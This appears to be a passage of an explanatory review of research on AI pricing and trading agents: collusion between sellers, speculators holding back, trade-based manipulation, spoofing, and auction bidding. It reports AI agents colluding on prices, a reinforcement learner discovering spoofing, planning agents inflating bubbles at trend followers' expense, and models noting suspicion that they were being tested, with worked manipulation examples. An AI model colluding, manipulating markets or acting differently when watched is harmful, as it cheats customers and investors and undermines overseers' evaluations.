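Firms increasingly let a language model rewrite an agent's instructions to improve its results. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested how this affects competition between two AI sellers that share the same instructions. After each round of simulated markets, another model read both sellers' records and notes and revised the instructions. It was told not to turn them into a secret channel. After three rounds, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly profit. The revised instructions recommended small, stable price differences, and they also worked in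 markets that the model that revised them had not seen.

However, total profit did not rise significantly, because the sellers already charged high prices at the start. The sellers also had more help than independent competitors normally would, because the optimiser saw both sides' private notes and wrote one set of instructions for both. This arrangement resembles two rivals buying their pricing software from the same company more than two rivals each improving their own.

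### Speculators that hold back

Traders can collude by trading less on what they know. Suppose two speculators learn that a share is worth $1 more than its current price, and each share either of them orders raises the price both pay by 0.47 cents. The table uses the competitive and cartel order sizes from Tran and Yu's version of a standard trading model, scaled up to whole shares.

| Shares ordered | Rise in price | Profit |
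|---|---|---|
| 71 each (competitive) | 67 cents | $23.60 each |
| 53 each (cartel) | 50 cents | $26.60 each |
| 80 by one, 53 by the other | 63 cents | $30.00 and $19.90 |

As with the two sellers, both speculators do better if both hold back, but each would gain by ordering more while the other holds back. The collusion condition requires δ to be at least (30.00 − 26.60)/(30.00 − 23.60), or about 0.53.

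In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein describes simulations he ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji to see whether Q-learners would find this restraint by themselves. Here, unlike in *The Limits of AI Trading*, the Q-learners are the speculators with private information. They trade with a market maker, a group of long-term investors, and "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. The learners earned more than competitive profits when there was little random trading and when there was a lot, but not in between, and they did so in a different way in each case.

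When there is little random trading, the price reveals how much the speculators have ordered. If one of them trades too heavily, the price moves past a certain level and the others respond by trading heavily too. The speculators learn that they earn more over time by trading lightly enough to avoid this response.

When there is a lot of random trading, nobody can tell from the price who ordered what, so punishment cannot work. The learners instead keep their orders small because of a flaw in how they learn. When a learner places a large order and random trades move the price against it, the loss lowers the value of large orders in its table. As it experiments less, it stops placing large orders, so the low value is never corrected. Bad luck affects small orders less, so the learner keeps placing them. Goldstein calls the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".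 Both make trading more costly for others and prices less accurate. In a further experiment, learners that could plan ahead also moved prices together for profit.

Tran and Yu found stronger support for the second route. In a market with ordinary noise, their Q-learners' order sizes moved 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. But when they forced one learner to trade more aggressively, the other did not react, and the extra trading made money. Learners that ignored future profit held back even more, so the threat of punishment can't be why they held back. With much less noise, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make aggressive trading unprofitable.

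### Is anyone enforcing the high price?

Tran and Yu test whether sellers would punish a price cut, which a high price alone does not show. They copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compare the two versions. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next period of the copy and 1.81 in the original. Even a seller that cares only about current profit would follow roughly 30% to 45% of a cut, so Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than that and the cut does not raise the profit of the seller that made it.

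They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model against three kinds of rival. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself:

| Rival during training | Price when paired with a copy | Response to a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model | About competitive | None |
| A program that repeats the model's last price | Above monopoly | None, so the cut pays |
| A program that keeps undercutting | Above monopoly | A full match, which made the cut lose money in four of nine training runs |

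In the main runs, the last two pairs earned almost identical profits, about one and a half times the competitive level. In one pair, each model had learned to expect punishment that its copy would never deliver, so a single newcomer that cut prices could take their customers. The models in the other pair could defend their price, but not very well, because cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them. A costly price war would have been a better deterrent, but the models almost never tried one, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a learner tries. No model learned to start a price war unless the researchers forced it to practise.

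One model trained to trade learned to order a quantity equal to the asset value given in its instructions. In one market, this earned it about as much as a cartel would earn. But it placed the same orders when it had no rival, so the profit came from luck rather than strategy.

Models without special training often had habits too. Tran and Yu multiplied every price by ten, as if the sellers had switched from dollars to dimes. This should make no difference to a strategic seller, but it shifted the results in six of seven tests of openly available models. The exception among models without special training was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which matched price cuts in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The eight sessions each lasted 100 periods, a third as long as the runs by Fish and colleagues, and prices were still falling at the end of two of the eight.

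These tests also weaken one piece of the earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues had found that each seller's price tended to follow its rival's last price, which is what punishment would produce. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model they had instructed to pursue only immediate profit, so the pattern does not prove that sellers are punishing each other.

Keppo and colleagues would reply that customers lose the same amount of money whatever causes the high price. That is true while the high price lasts, but the cause affects how long it lasts and what would end it. A new competitor can break up a habit of high pricing much more easily than a cartel that retaliates.

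### What breaks collusion up

Most of these experiments use two identical agents, and real competitors differ. Keppo and colleagues tested how much this matters with a version of DeepSeek-R1, in ten runs of up to 1,000 periods for each combination of sellers. They measured how far prices ended above 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers:

| Sellers | Price above 1.47 |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
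| One patient model and one that wants only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two patient models, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

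Differences in patience, information and type of program all reduced prices. The language models could not steer the Q-learners, which jumped between prices, and eventually cut their own prices. A difference in model size had little effect, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's price.

The table understates how much the larger groups of sellers overcharged, because the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The experiment's demand formula puts that price at about 1.33 with four sellers and 1.31 with five. Four sellers charged about 23% above the competitive price, and five charged about 15% above it. Extra competitors still make coordination harder, since the five sellers never settled on a stable price.

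High prices were also harder to disrupt when the sellers used a more capable model. With GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 57% above the competitive price. They still charged 36% above it when one of them pursued only immediate profit, and 42% above it when one could not see the other's past prices.

Instructions matter at least as much as the mix of sellers. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, prices dropped nearly to cost, well below the ordinary competitive level. In Garra's experiments, a warning only reduced the overcharge. Deducting the damages a colluding firm could expect to pay brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller that priced at random worked best. Small changes in wording can also have little effect. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, which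 should have made collusion harder, the average price barely changed.

This sensitivity to wording makes it difficult to predict what real sellers' agents will do. Competition might push firms towards less collusive instructions. When Fish and colleagues paired a seller using the first version of their instructions with one using the second, both charged more than the competitive price, but the second seller was more willing to undercut and earned more. A firm that tested both versions against such a rival would choose the second. But small shops may never run such tests. Many will rent the same few models and use whatever instructions come with the software, and in several of these experiments, pairs of identical agents colluded most easily.

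### Sellers that undercut one another into bankruptcy

Language models can also compete far too hard. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms selling an identical product, which cost them $1 a unit, over 365 days. Each day about 30 customers arrived, compared a few firms each and bought from the cheapest. Each firm paid $2 a day in overheads, plus a daily tax of 5% of its cash, and left the market for good if its cash ran out.

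When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt. These firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and the survivors then raised their prices to about three and a half times cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and their prices settled at a little under twice cost.

Greater price transparency made matters worse. Telling firms to keep their prices above cost and not to follow rivals' price cuts helped when customers saw only one or three firms. When customers compared all five, at least 65% of firms still failed, even if all had received the instruction.

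Theory explains part of the contrast with the experiments on collusion. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, the products differ somewhat, so a small price cut wins only some of the rival's customers. With identical products, the cheapest seller wins every customer who sees its price. If five such sellers share a market equally and one can take all of it by undercutting slightly, collusion lasts only if δ is at least 0.8, compared with 0.5 for two sellers. Theory does not explain why anyone would keep selling below cost, which is a mistake. The tax probably made that mistake more likely to bankrupt a firm, because it halves a firm's idle cash in two weeks and leaves little to cover losses.

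Karten and colleagues also trained a small model with reinforcement learning to keep the market stable. The share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%, and untrained rivals benefited too. Prices settled near $2. With 30 sales a day shared among five firms, overheads add about 33 cents to the cost of each sale, so $2 leaves a comfortable margin even after some tax. A competition authority might not welcome this result, because the trained seller refuses to follow price cuts and keeps everyone's prices well above cost.

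A second simulation covered fraud in a market where 12 sellers offered used cars to 12 buyers. One dishonest agent ran several of the sellers under separate names and passed off poor cars as good ones. When a name's reputation fell too far, the agent dropped it and opened a new one. The fraudulent sellers took less than 5% of revenue when they were three of the 12, and 10% to 17% when they were nine. With nine, buyers also made about 40% fewer bids, so honest sellers lost business too. In a test with six false names, telling buyers to check whether the price, description and reputation were consistent cut the fraudulent sellers' share by about 30%.

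### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations around 2017. Stations did not announce they were using it, so Stephanie Assad and three co-authors inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Their results were published in 2024. According to a summary by Keppo and colleagues, profit margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software.

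Lower costs or better forecasts do not easily explain this pattern, because they should help a station whether or not its neighbour has the software. The pattern fits the theory of tacit collusion, in which both sides have to take part, and the experiments in which different types of program failed to coordinate. But the study does not show whether the software learned to punish price cuts or its designers wrote it to match rivals quickly. The study also predates language models that can set prices.

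A broader study of US firms, which Fish and colleagues cite, found that firms adopting AI pricing raised their markups faster than others. This is much less direct evidence of collusion, because markups can rise when firms know more about what customers will pay as well as when competition weakens.

There is no comparable evidence for trading. Goldstein points out that market data do not show which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can compare markets before and after traders adopt a learning program.

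### Do simulated agents behave like deployed ones?

Goldstein argues that results from experiments with AI agents are quite credible for real markets. Volunteers may act differently in a laboratory than at work, but AI agents largely avoid this problem because they "do not know the difference between the two".

This is true of Q-learners, the programs in Goldstein's own experiments, because they have only a table of numbers and no way to represent the idea of a test. It is not always true of recent language models. During safety tests, the output of some models has included the suspicion that they were being tested.

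Those tests were about safety, not prices, and a model might be less likely to identify a routine list of sales figures as a test. If it does, it might avoid anything that looks like price-fixing, in which case experiments would understate the danger. Or it might recognise a textbook pricing game and play the collusive solution, in which case they would overstate it. Researchers could check the models' written reasoning for signs that they had identified a test, but the reasoning might not include them.

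Even for Q-learners, an experiment is realistic only if its market is. A program that behaves identically in the laboratory and on an exchange will still get different results if the exchange has more competitors, changing costs or different kinds of rivals. Tran and Yu's models changed their prices when the currency unit changed, and Keppo and colleagues' models changed theirs when the rival changed. For both kinds of agent, these differences between markets probably cause more error than any difference in behaviour under observation.

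## How trading agents learn to move prices for profit

Colluding speculators earn more by trading less. Speculators can also profit by trading heavily, if this draws in people who follow price trends. This is called trade-based manipulation, and it uses real trades rather than false rumours. Simulated agents have learned to do it together without communicating, but no learning agent is publicly known to have discovered it in a live market.

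### Buying in order to sell to the crowd

Suppose a share trades at $100, and two speculators know that next week's news will make it worth $104. Every 100 shares that traders buy raise the price by $1, and every 100 they sell lower it by $1. The speculators buy 200 shares each, which raises the price to $104, and they pay an average of $102 per share.

If they hold the shares until the news comes out, each makes $2 a share, or $400. That is ordinary informed trading, and it makes the price more accurate. But trend followers notice the rise and buy 150 shares for every dollar the price has risen, or 600 in all, which pushes the price to $110. The speculators then sell all their shares instead of waiting for the news. Their sales lower the price to $106, so they receive $108 a share on average and make $1,200 each. When the news arrives and the price settles at $104, the followers, who paid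 an average of $107, lose $3 a share.

The scheme needs followers, and it needs the speculators to sell at the right moment:

| What happens | First speculator's profit | Second speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold until the news | $400 | $400 |
| Both sell before the news, but nobody has followed the trend | $0 | $0 |
| Both sell together at the peak | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| The first sells at the peak, just ahead of the second | $1,400 | $1,000 |
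| The first sells before the followers buy | $200 | $400 |

Without followers, the speculators' own sales take the price from $104 back to $100, and they get back what they paid. With followers, each speculator gains by selling just before the other. A speculator who expects this may sell even earlier. If one sells as soon as the price reaches $104, the price drops to $102. The followers then see only half the rise and buy half as many shares, so the price peaks at $105.

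J. Bradford De Long and three co-authors showed in 1990 that rational speculators can profit by amplifying the trades of trend followers instead of countering them.

### Agents that plan ahead

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes work by Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji on whether learning agents can overcome this coordination problem. Their simulated market has a few informed speculators, along with investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs who can trade against mispricing only to a limited extent.

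The Q-learners in the same team's collusion experiments only reacted to past results. The new speculators also have a planning module, which lets them anticipate how a trade now will change the market they face later. This helps because a speculator profits from a bubble only when it sells at the end. A purely reactive learner would probably have to buy, wait and sell by chance before it could learn that buying was worthwhile.

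The planning agents settled on a price path much like the one in the example. As Goldstein describes it, when an asset's value rises, they buy together and push the price well above the new value, then sell until the price returns to it. They profit from both the rise and the fall, at the expense of the trend followers. They can also create a "negative bubble" by selling until the price is too low and then buying back.

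Dou identifies two obstacles to this kind of cooperation. Once a bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others. Before a large bubble has formed, the others can do little to punish a speculator who stops cooperating. The agents overcame both obstacles by using what Dou calls "compounded price-trigger rules". Goldstein says these resemble the price triggers in the collusion experiments but are more complex. The agents take their signals from the price, so they do not need to exchange messages.

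Volatility rose as a result. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, describes a "crash-like reversal" when the agents sell. Neither Dou's account nor Goldstein's gives the size of the rise in volatility, so it is hard to compare with effects such as that of shared risk rules.

This experiment is important because the agents discovered the strategy themselves. But the researchers chose a market that suits this strategy, with few speculators, weak arbitrageurs and many trend followers. The agents converged on creating bubbles when trend following was strong, and the experiment does not show how many real markets meet that condition.

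### Spoofing

Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Unlike a trade-based manipulator, who has to buy real shares, a spoofer hopes the misleading orders never trade.

Suppose the best offer to buy a share is $100.00 and the best offer to sell is $100.02, with 1,000 shares waiting on each side of the order book. The shares for sale include 100 that a spoofer is genuinely offering at $100.03. The spoofer then places orders to buy 5,000 shares at $99.98, just far enough below the best price that they probably won't trade in the next second. Buy orders now account for 86% of the shares in the book instead of 50%. Programs that treat this as a sign that the price will rise start buying, and one of them takes the genuine offer at $100.03. The spoofer then cancels the orders for 5,000 shares, having sold for 3 cents a share more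 than an immediate sale would have brought. The main danger for the spoofer is that someone sells a large block before the orders are canceled, leaving the spoofer with 5,000 unwanted shares.

Spoofing can fool only traders who use the order book. Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman studied such traders in a simulated market in 2017. *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data* (2022) notes that they mixed "zero-intelligence" traders with traders who learn from the order book what prices to expect. Learning from the book was useful when nobody spoofed, but a spoofer could push prices in the direction it wanted, which generally reduced the traders' combined gains. When the traders could choose their strategies again, fewer used the book, though some still did in most versions of the market.

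*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a market with 1,000 slower traders and 10 fast ones that predicted short-term price moves from the order book. Spoofing harmed the fast traders, and larger fake orders harmed them more, up to a limit. Smaller fake orders drew a weaker response and earned the spoofer less.

That spoofer followed a strategy the researcher had written by hand. Later in the same work, the researcher replaced it with a reinforcement learner rewarded only for profit, which discovered spoofing by itself. When the researcher changed the rewards to discourage anything that looked like spoofing, the learner still made a profit, but less than it would have by spoofing. A firm that rewards its agent only for profit is therefore in effect rewarding it for spoofing wherever spoofing works.

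### A manipulator by design

An agent's label can be misleading. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of agents on hourly prices of the cryptocurrencies AAVE, ETC and SUI from March 2024 to February 2026. Every agent earned a reward for returns relative to volatility, minus trading costs and a penalty for holding a coin during a crash. The researchers then adjusted the reward for each type and counted the hours in which its strategy lost more than 2%:

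| Agent | Change to its reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrageur | Penalties for volatility and frequent trading | A moderate number of bad spells and the steadiest risk-adjusted returns |
| Manipulator | A bonus for frequent trading and less weight on later rewards | The fewest bad spells, but the longest |
| Herd-follower | A bonus for holding more after rises and less after falls | The most bad spells, but the shortest |

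The manipulator traded often because the researchers rewarded it for doing so. They meant this reward to represent front-running (trading ahead of other people's orders) and wash trading (trading with oneself to fake activity). But each agent traded alone against recorded prices that its orders could not change, so the manipulator could not manipulate the market, and its bad spells were losses only in its own account.

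The results are also preliminary. The researchers judged them by eye from about 1,750 hours per coin, and say they came from one training run per set-up. One version of the arbitrageur learned never to trade two of the coins. The experiment helps show how the choice of reward shapes an agent's habits, but it is not evidence that agents discover manipulation.

### Learning that a crisis pays

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might learn that "stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* reported the warning. Hall had raised the same concern in 2024.

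Some traders profit from turmoil. Market makers can charge wider spreads, and anyone who sold before a fall can buy back at a lower price. Suppose a share trades at $96 and many investors have stop-loss orders at $95. An agent that sells enough to bring the price down to $95 will trigger those orders. If the resulting sales push the price to $90, the agent can buy back at a profit. This is the earlier scheme in reverse, with stop-loss orders in place of the trend followers.

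A reinforcement learner could learn to cause a crisis without having any concept of one. If heavy selling has tended to come just before profitable turmoil, the learner raises its estimate of the value of heavy selling. But large crises are rare, so a learner would get few chances to make the connection, and an attempt to cause one could lose a great deal of money. Small sell-offs are a more likely starting point because they happen often. An agent could also learn the tactic in a simulator, if the simulator were realistic enough. The committee's warning described a possibility and did not rest on a known case.

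### What has happened in live markets

People have used software to manipulate markets with tactics they chose themselves. Navinder Sarao, the London trader whom US authorities accused of adding to the selling pressure in the 2010 Flash Crash, used a customised program and pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016. In 2020, JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing by its traders in precious metals and US government bonds.

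The lack of a known case involving a learning agent is only weak reassurance, because outsiders would find one hard to recognise. Price patterns offer an indirect check, because if trend followers regularly drove large bubbles, price moves in one direction should tend to continue for a while. In *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, Aldridge (2026) looked for this in the hourly cryptocurrency data. If each hour's price move were unrelated to the last, the variance of two-hour moves would be twice that of one-hour moves. It was only 1.0% to 1.7% higher, a difference small enough to be chance. Large falls did come in clusters, but Aldridge attributes this to volatile periods in general. The test could still have missed bubbles that lasted only minutes, or occasional ones whose effect was diluted in a two-year average.

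### Would competition remove the profit?

Rivals who know an asset's value can profit by trading against a bubble. Suppose that in the first example a third trader also knows the share is worth $104, and sells 400 shares while the followers buy 600. The price peaks at $106, and the speculators sell at an average of $104. Each makes $400, no more than by holding honestly until the news. But a trader who doesn't already own the shares has to borrow them to sell, and may run out of money if the price keeps rising before the news arrives. This is why it matters that the arbitrageurs in Dou's market can trade only a limited amount.

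Better-informed followers would also help, since people who keep paying $107 for something worth $104 have a reason to stop. They may not stop altogether, because trends and order books often contain real information, as in the example, where the first $4 of the rise was justified. Wang and Wellman's traders kept using the order book for a similar reason. Manipulation can continue as long as it doesn't make the information so unreliable that everyone ignores it.

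LLM agents may add to the number of traders who follow price trends. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found that language models trading in a simulated auction expected recent price moves to continue and gave most weight to the latest ones. In other experiments, some reasoning models traded mainly on an asset's underlying value, which would dampen a bubble. The effect on real markets will depend partly on which models investors use and how they instruct them.

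More rivals can even make the problem worse. Aldridge's mathematical model contains a "herd" that always trades in the direction of the last price move. Other traders can join the herd, trade against it or stay out. Their expected profit per trade is:

Joining: λ × h × q − κ

Trading against: −λ × h × q − κ

Here h is the size of the herd, λ is how far each unit of trading moves the price, q is the chance that the price keeps moving in the same direction, and κ is the fee. Trading against the herd always loses money. With λ = 1, h = 0.3 and κ = 0.2, joining it is profitable if q is above two thirds. If nobody joins, q is 0.62, so joining loses money. If everyone joins, the newcomers make trends last longer, which raises q to 0.72 and makes joining profitable.

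The outcome in this market therefore depended on how many learning agents joined at the start. Almost all gave up when 15% joined at the start, but when 40% did, 98% ended up joining and the average run of falling prices lengthened from 2.6 periods to 3.6. These agents received no bonus for following or amplifying trends.

The model is harsher than most real markets, because its price has no underlying value to return to and the herd never learns or runs out of money. A trader who knew what the asset was worth could profit by betting against the herd, as in the example with the third trader. Aldridge also finds that market makers can calm the market, since they earn a spread for taking the other side. When no other traders join the herd, market makers shorten the average run of falls to 2.0 periods. But if too much money joins the herd, the market makers all leave at once, and they return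 only after that money has fallen well below the level at which they left.

Competition is probably a strong check on manipulation of large companies' shares, where many well-funded traders estimate what each company is worth. It should be a weaker check on manipulation of small cryptocurrencies, which have no earnings to base a price on and fewer traders able to bet against a bubble.

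## Strategic bidding by AI systems in auctions

A bidder in an auction can gain by working out how little it needs to bid. This is simpler than moving a share price for profit, which works only if other traders react to the move. Whether bidding this low is profitable depends on the auction's payment rule, which also has a large effect on how learning programs end up behaving.

### What each payment rule rewards

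Take a bidder who values an item at 100 and faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Average profit, first-price | Average profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25% | 18.75 | 21.9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 75 | 75% | 18.75 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | 50 |

In the second-price auction, where the rival's bid sets the price, the bidder does best by bidding the full 100. In the first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the bidder does best by bidding 50. If the rival never bids above 40, the best first-price bid drops to 40, while in the second-price auction no bid does better than 100.

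First-price bidders therefore have to learn about one another, and the result depends on how they learn.

### Q-learners that settle on low bids

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learners bid against each other a million times for an item worth 1 to both. Each could choose from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95. They had no memory of past auctions except a running estimate of each bid's value, so they could not learn a rule such as "punish a rival who outbids me". Two fully rational bidders in a single auction would both bid 0.95, whether the winner paid its own bid or the losing bid.

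Over 1,000 repetitions, the seller's average revenue was 0.95 in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price auctions.

The low bids come from a cycle. When both learners bid 0.30, each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One of them eventually tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65. The other earns nothing, so it tries different bids and at some point also bids 0.35. Each then earns only 0.325, which is less than the 0.35 that its table still records for a bid of 0.30, so both tend to lower their bids again. In a second-price auction, a learner whose rival bids 0.30 earns 0.70 with any higher bid, whether 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no reason to lower its bid.

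Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against others. Restricting the learners' experiments to neighbouring bids changed little, which counts against the idea that low bids persisted because profitable higher bids are harder to find by chance in a first-price auction. When second-price learners started at low bids, their bids rose to the competitive level, which suggests that their high bids did not depend on the starting point. When the researchers added an artificial pull towards lower bids, bids fell below the competitive level in second-price auctions too.

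The remedy was to tell the losing bidder the winning bid. The learner can then calculate what every other bid would have earned. If its rival bid 0.35, a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing, so the learner lowers its estimate of what 0.30 earns and stops favoring that bid. With this information, bids rose almost to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders similar information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price.

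Researchers dispute how widely these results apply. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depended on the learners' starting estimates, which the original experiment had set above anything a learner could earn. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) varied many settings at once and found that, for Q-learners with fixed values, the payment rule made almost no difference to revenue on average. Adding bidders had a far larger effect. Second-price auctions earned more when the programs learned which bid pays best from information about each auction, while first-price auctions earned more when the programs spread a fixed budget over many auctions.

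Rawat warns that bidding software that is saving its budget can look just like colluding software in the data, even though the payment rule that raises revenue from one kind lowers it from the other. A seller who sees low bids therefore needs to know which kind is bidding.

Disclosure also has limits. Banchio and Skrzypacz acknowledge that learners with a memory of recent bids could use the extra information to monitor each other. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026) models another problem, in which the seller inflates the winning bid it reports to losers. If the real winning bid was 0.40 and the seller reports 0.60, a learner that trusts the report will bid too much next time, and it can't detect the fraud from its own records of lost auctions.

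### Language models as bidders

Language models can bid sensibly without a million practice auctions, but their performance varies widely. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran one-off auctions with three bidders and compared the bids with the theoretical optimum. The table gives the average error as a share of the average optimal bid. The researchers reconstructed the human figures from published experiments.

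| Bidder | First-price, own value known | Second-price, own value known | First-price, value uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 6% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 9% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 10% | 54% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30% |

The older models mostly bid too much in first-price auctions, as people do. GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly when it was told what the item was worth to it.

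It did much worse in the last column, where the item was worth the same to everyone but each bidder had only a rough estimate of its value. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high, so bidders who don't allow for this tend to overpay. This is called the winner's curse. Most things that firms bid for, from oil fields to radio spectrum, have an uncertain value. The result rests on only 30 bids by a model from August 2025, and current models may well do better. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* found that bidders based on ChatGPT and DeepSeek also deviated systematically from optimal bidding in auctions of this kind.

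Some of the errors come from applying the same strategy to every auction. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found that GPT-4o bid 82% of its value in first-price auctions, where two thirds would have been best, and 88% in second-price auctions, where it should have bid 100%. Newer models usually gave the right answer, but some wordings still led to errors. Claude Sonnet 5 bid its exact value under an ordinary description of the second-price rule. When the researchers described the same rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, its average error rose to $8.70 on items worth at most $49. In many of these cases, it had correctly worked out the best bid for a first-price auction instead. GPT-5 did not make this mistake.

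Changing the auction format helped the weaker models more reliably than explaining the rule did. In an ascending auction, the price rises and the bidder only has to decide whether to stay in, which makes the safe strategy obvious. Google's small open model Gemma 3 underbid by an average of $5.30 with sealed bids but by only 30 cents in the ascending auction.

Bidders in a one-off auction have no chance to learn to keep their bids low. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 bid against each other in up to 300 rounds of the same first-price auction, with an item worth the same to both. As in their pricing experiments, the result depended on the wording of the instructions. Bidders reminded that higher bids win more often paid nearly the full value. Bidders reminded that lower bids cost less each earned 11.5% of the item's value per round, so the seller received only about 77% of it. After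 each round, these bidders were told what bid would have been enough to win, the kind of information that had stopped Q-learning algorithms from keeping bids low. Sharing this information seems to work when the software uses it to recalculate the value of every bid, which a language model does not necessarily do.

AI agents can coordinate openly when they can communicate. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could message each other, although groups that colluded more often earned less overall. A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, reports strongly anticompetitive conduct in 75% of games with Grok 4 and 23% with GPT-4o. Another language model rated the conduct, so the ranking of models is only rough.

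### Advertising auctions

For years, software has bid for most buyers of online advertising. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022) cites a 2020 estimate that automatic bidding accounted for more than 80% of online advertising traffic. The advertiser sets a goal, and the program chooses the bids. The program often belongs to the company running the auction.

The goal is usually not profit. As Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, explain, a typical program tries to win as much value as possible while meeting a minimum return on spending:

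maximise total value won, subject to total value won ≥ τ × total spending

Here τ is the advertiser's target return, such as $2 of value for every dollar spent. The program predicts each advertising slot's value and multiplies every prediction by the same number to get its bids. It raises the multiplier when the return is above target and lowers it when the return is below.

This goal can put advertisements in the wrong place. In this example both advertisers have a target of 1, and the auctions are second-price:

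| | Value to Shop A | Value to Shop B | A's bid (11 × value) | B's bid (1 × value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | $100 | $0 | $1,100 | $0 |
| Slot 2 | $10 | $100 | $110 | $100 |

Shop A gets the first slot, which is worth $100 to it, for free, and this leaves it far above its target. It can then pay $100 for the second slot, which is worth only $10 to it, and still get $110 of value for $100. A bidder that cared about profit wouldn't buy the second slot at that price. The second slot is worth $100 to Shop B, so Shop B can't outbid Shop A without paying more than the slot is worth. The two slots produce $110 of value instead of the $200 they would produce if each shop had one.

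As the second slot's value to Shop A shrinks towards zero, the total approaches half of the best possible total. Gagan Aggarwal and co-authors proved in 2019 that no equilibrium of the second-price auction does worse than this if bidders avoid plainly bad strategies. *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (2023) reports the same limit of one half for first-price auctions. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) notes that the second-price result also holds when advertisers have budgets.

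First-price auctions have a better guarantee when bidders seek profit. They are already known to achieve at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86%, of the best possible value if bidders' values are independent. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) proves that this guarantee rises towards 100% when the strongest few bidders have similar values. All these figures are worst cases, and a typical auction may lose very little.

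The multipliers may also never settle. When one program raises its bids, its rivals pay more in second-price auctions and fall below their targets, so they lower their bids. That makes the first program's purchases cheaper, and it raises its bids again. Earlier research showed that these adjustments can repeat forever in fairly regular patterns. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the adjustments can also be chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in the starting bids eventually leads to completely different prices. This can happen with just two bidders and two items if the programs adjust in large steps. For smooth adjustment, the proof relies on an elaborate arrangement of items and minimum prices, so it does not show that real advertising auctions are chaotic.

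Chaos would make the auctions hard to forecast and audit, but not necessarily more wasteful. Anagnostides and colleagues cite proofs that, for closely related bidding programs, advertisers get at least half the best possible value even if bids never settle. These proofs count each advertiser's value only up to what it could pay.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 system that bid for about a thousand advertisers in roughly a hundred million live auctions a day on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. When each agent pursued only its own advertiser's results, the agents bid up one another's costs and everyone did worse. The developers fixed this by also rewarding each agent for the advertisers' combined results. This helps advertisers, but a similar arrangement made by rival advertisers among themselves would closely resemble a cartel.

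### Messages hidden in spectrum bids

People have already found damaging strategies within auction rules, which gives some idea of what an AI system better at searching for them might find. From August 1996 to January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold 1,479 licences to use radio spectrum for mobile phones. Bidding took place in rounds, and every licence stayed open until nobody wanted to raise the bid on any of them. Bidders could see who had bid what, and could enter any whole-dollar amount above the minimum.

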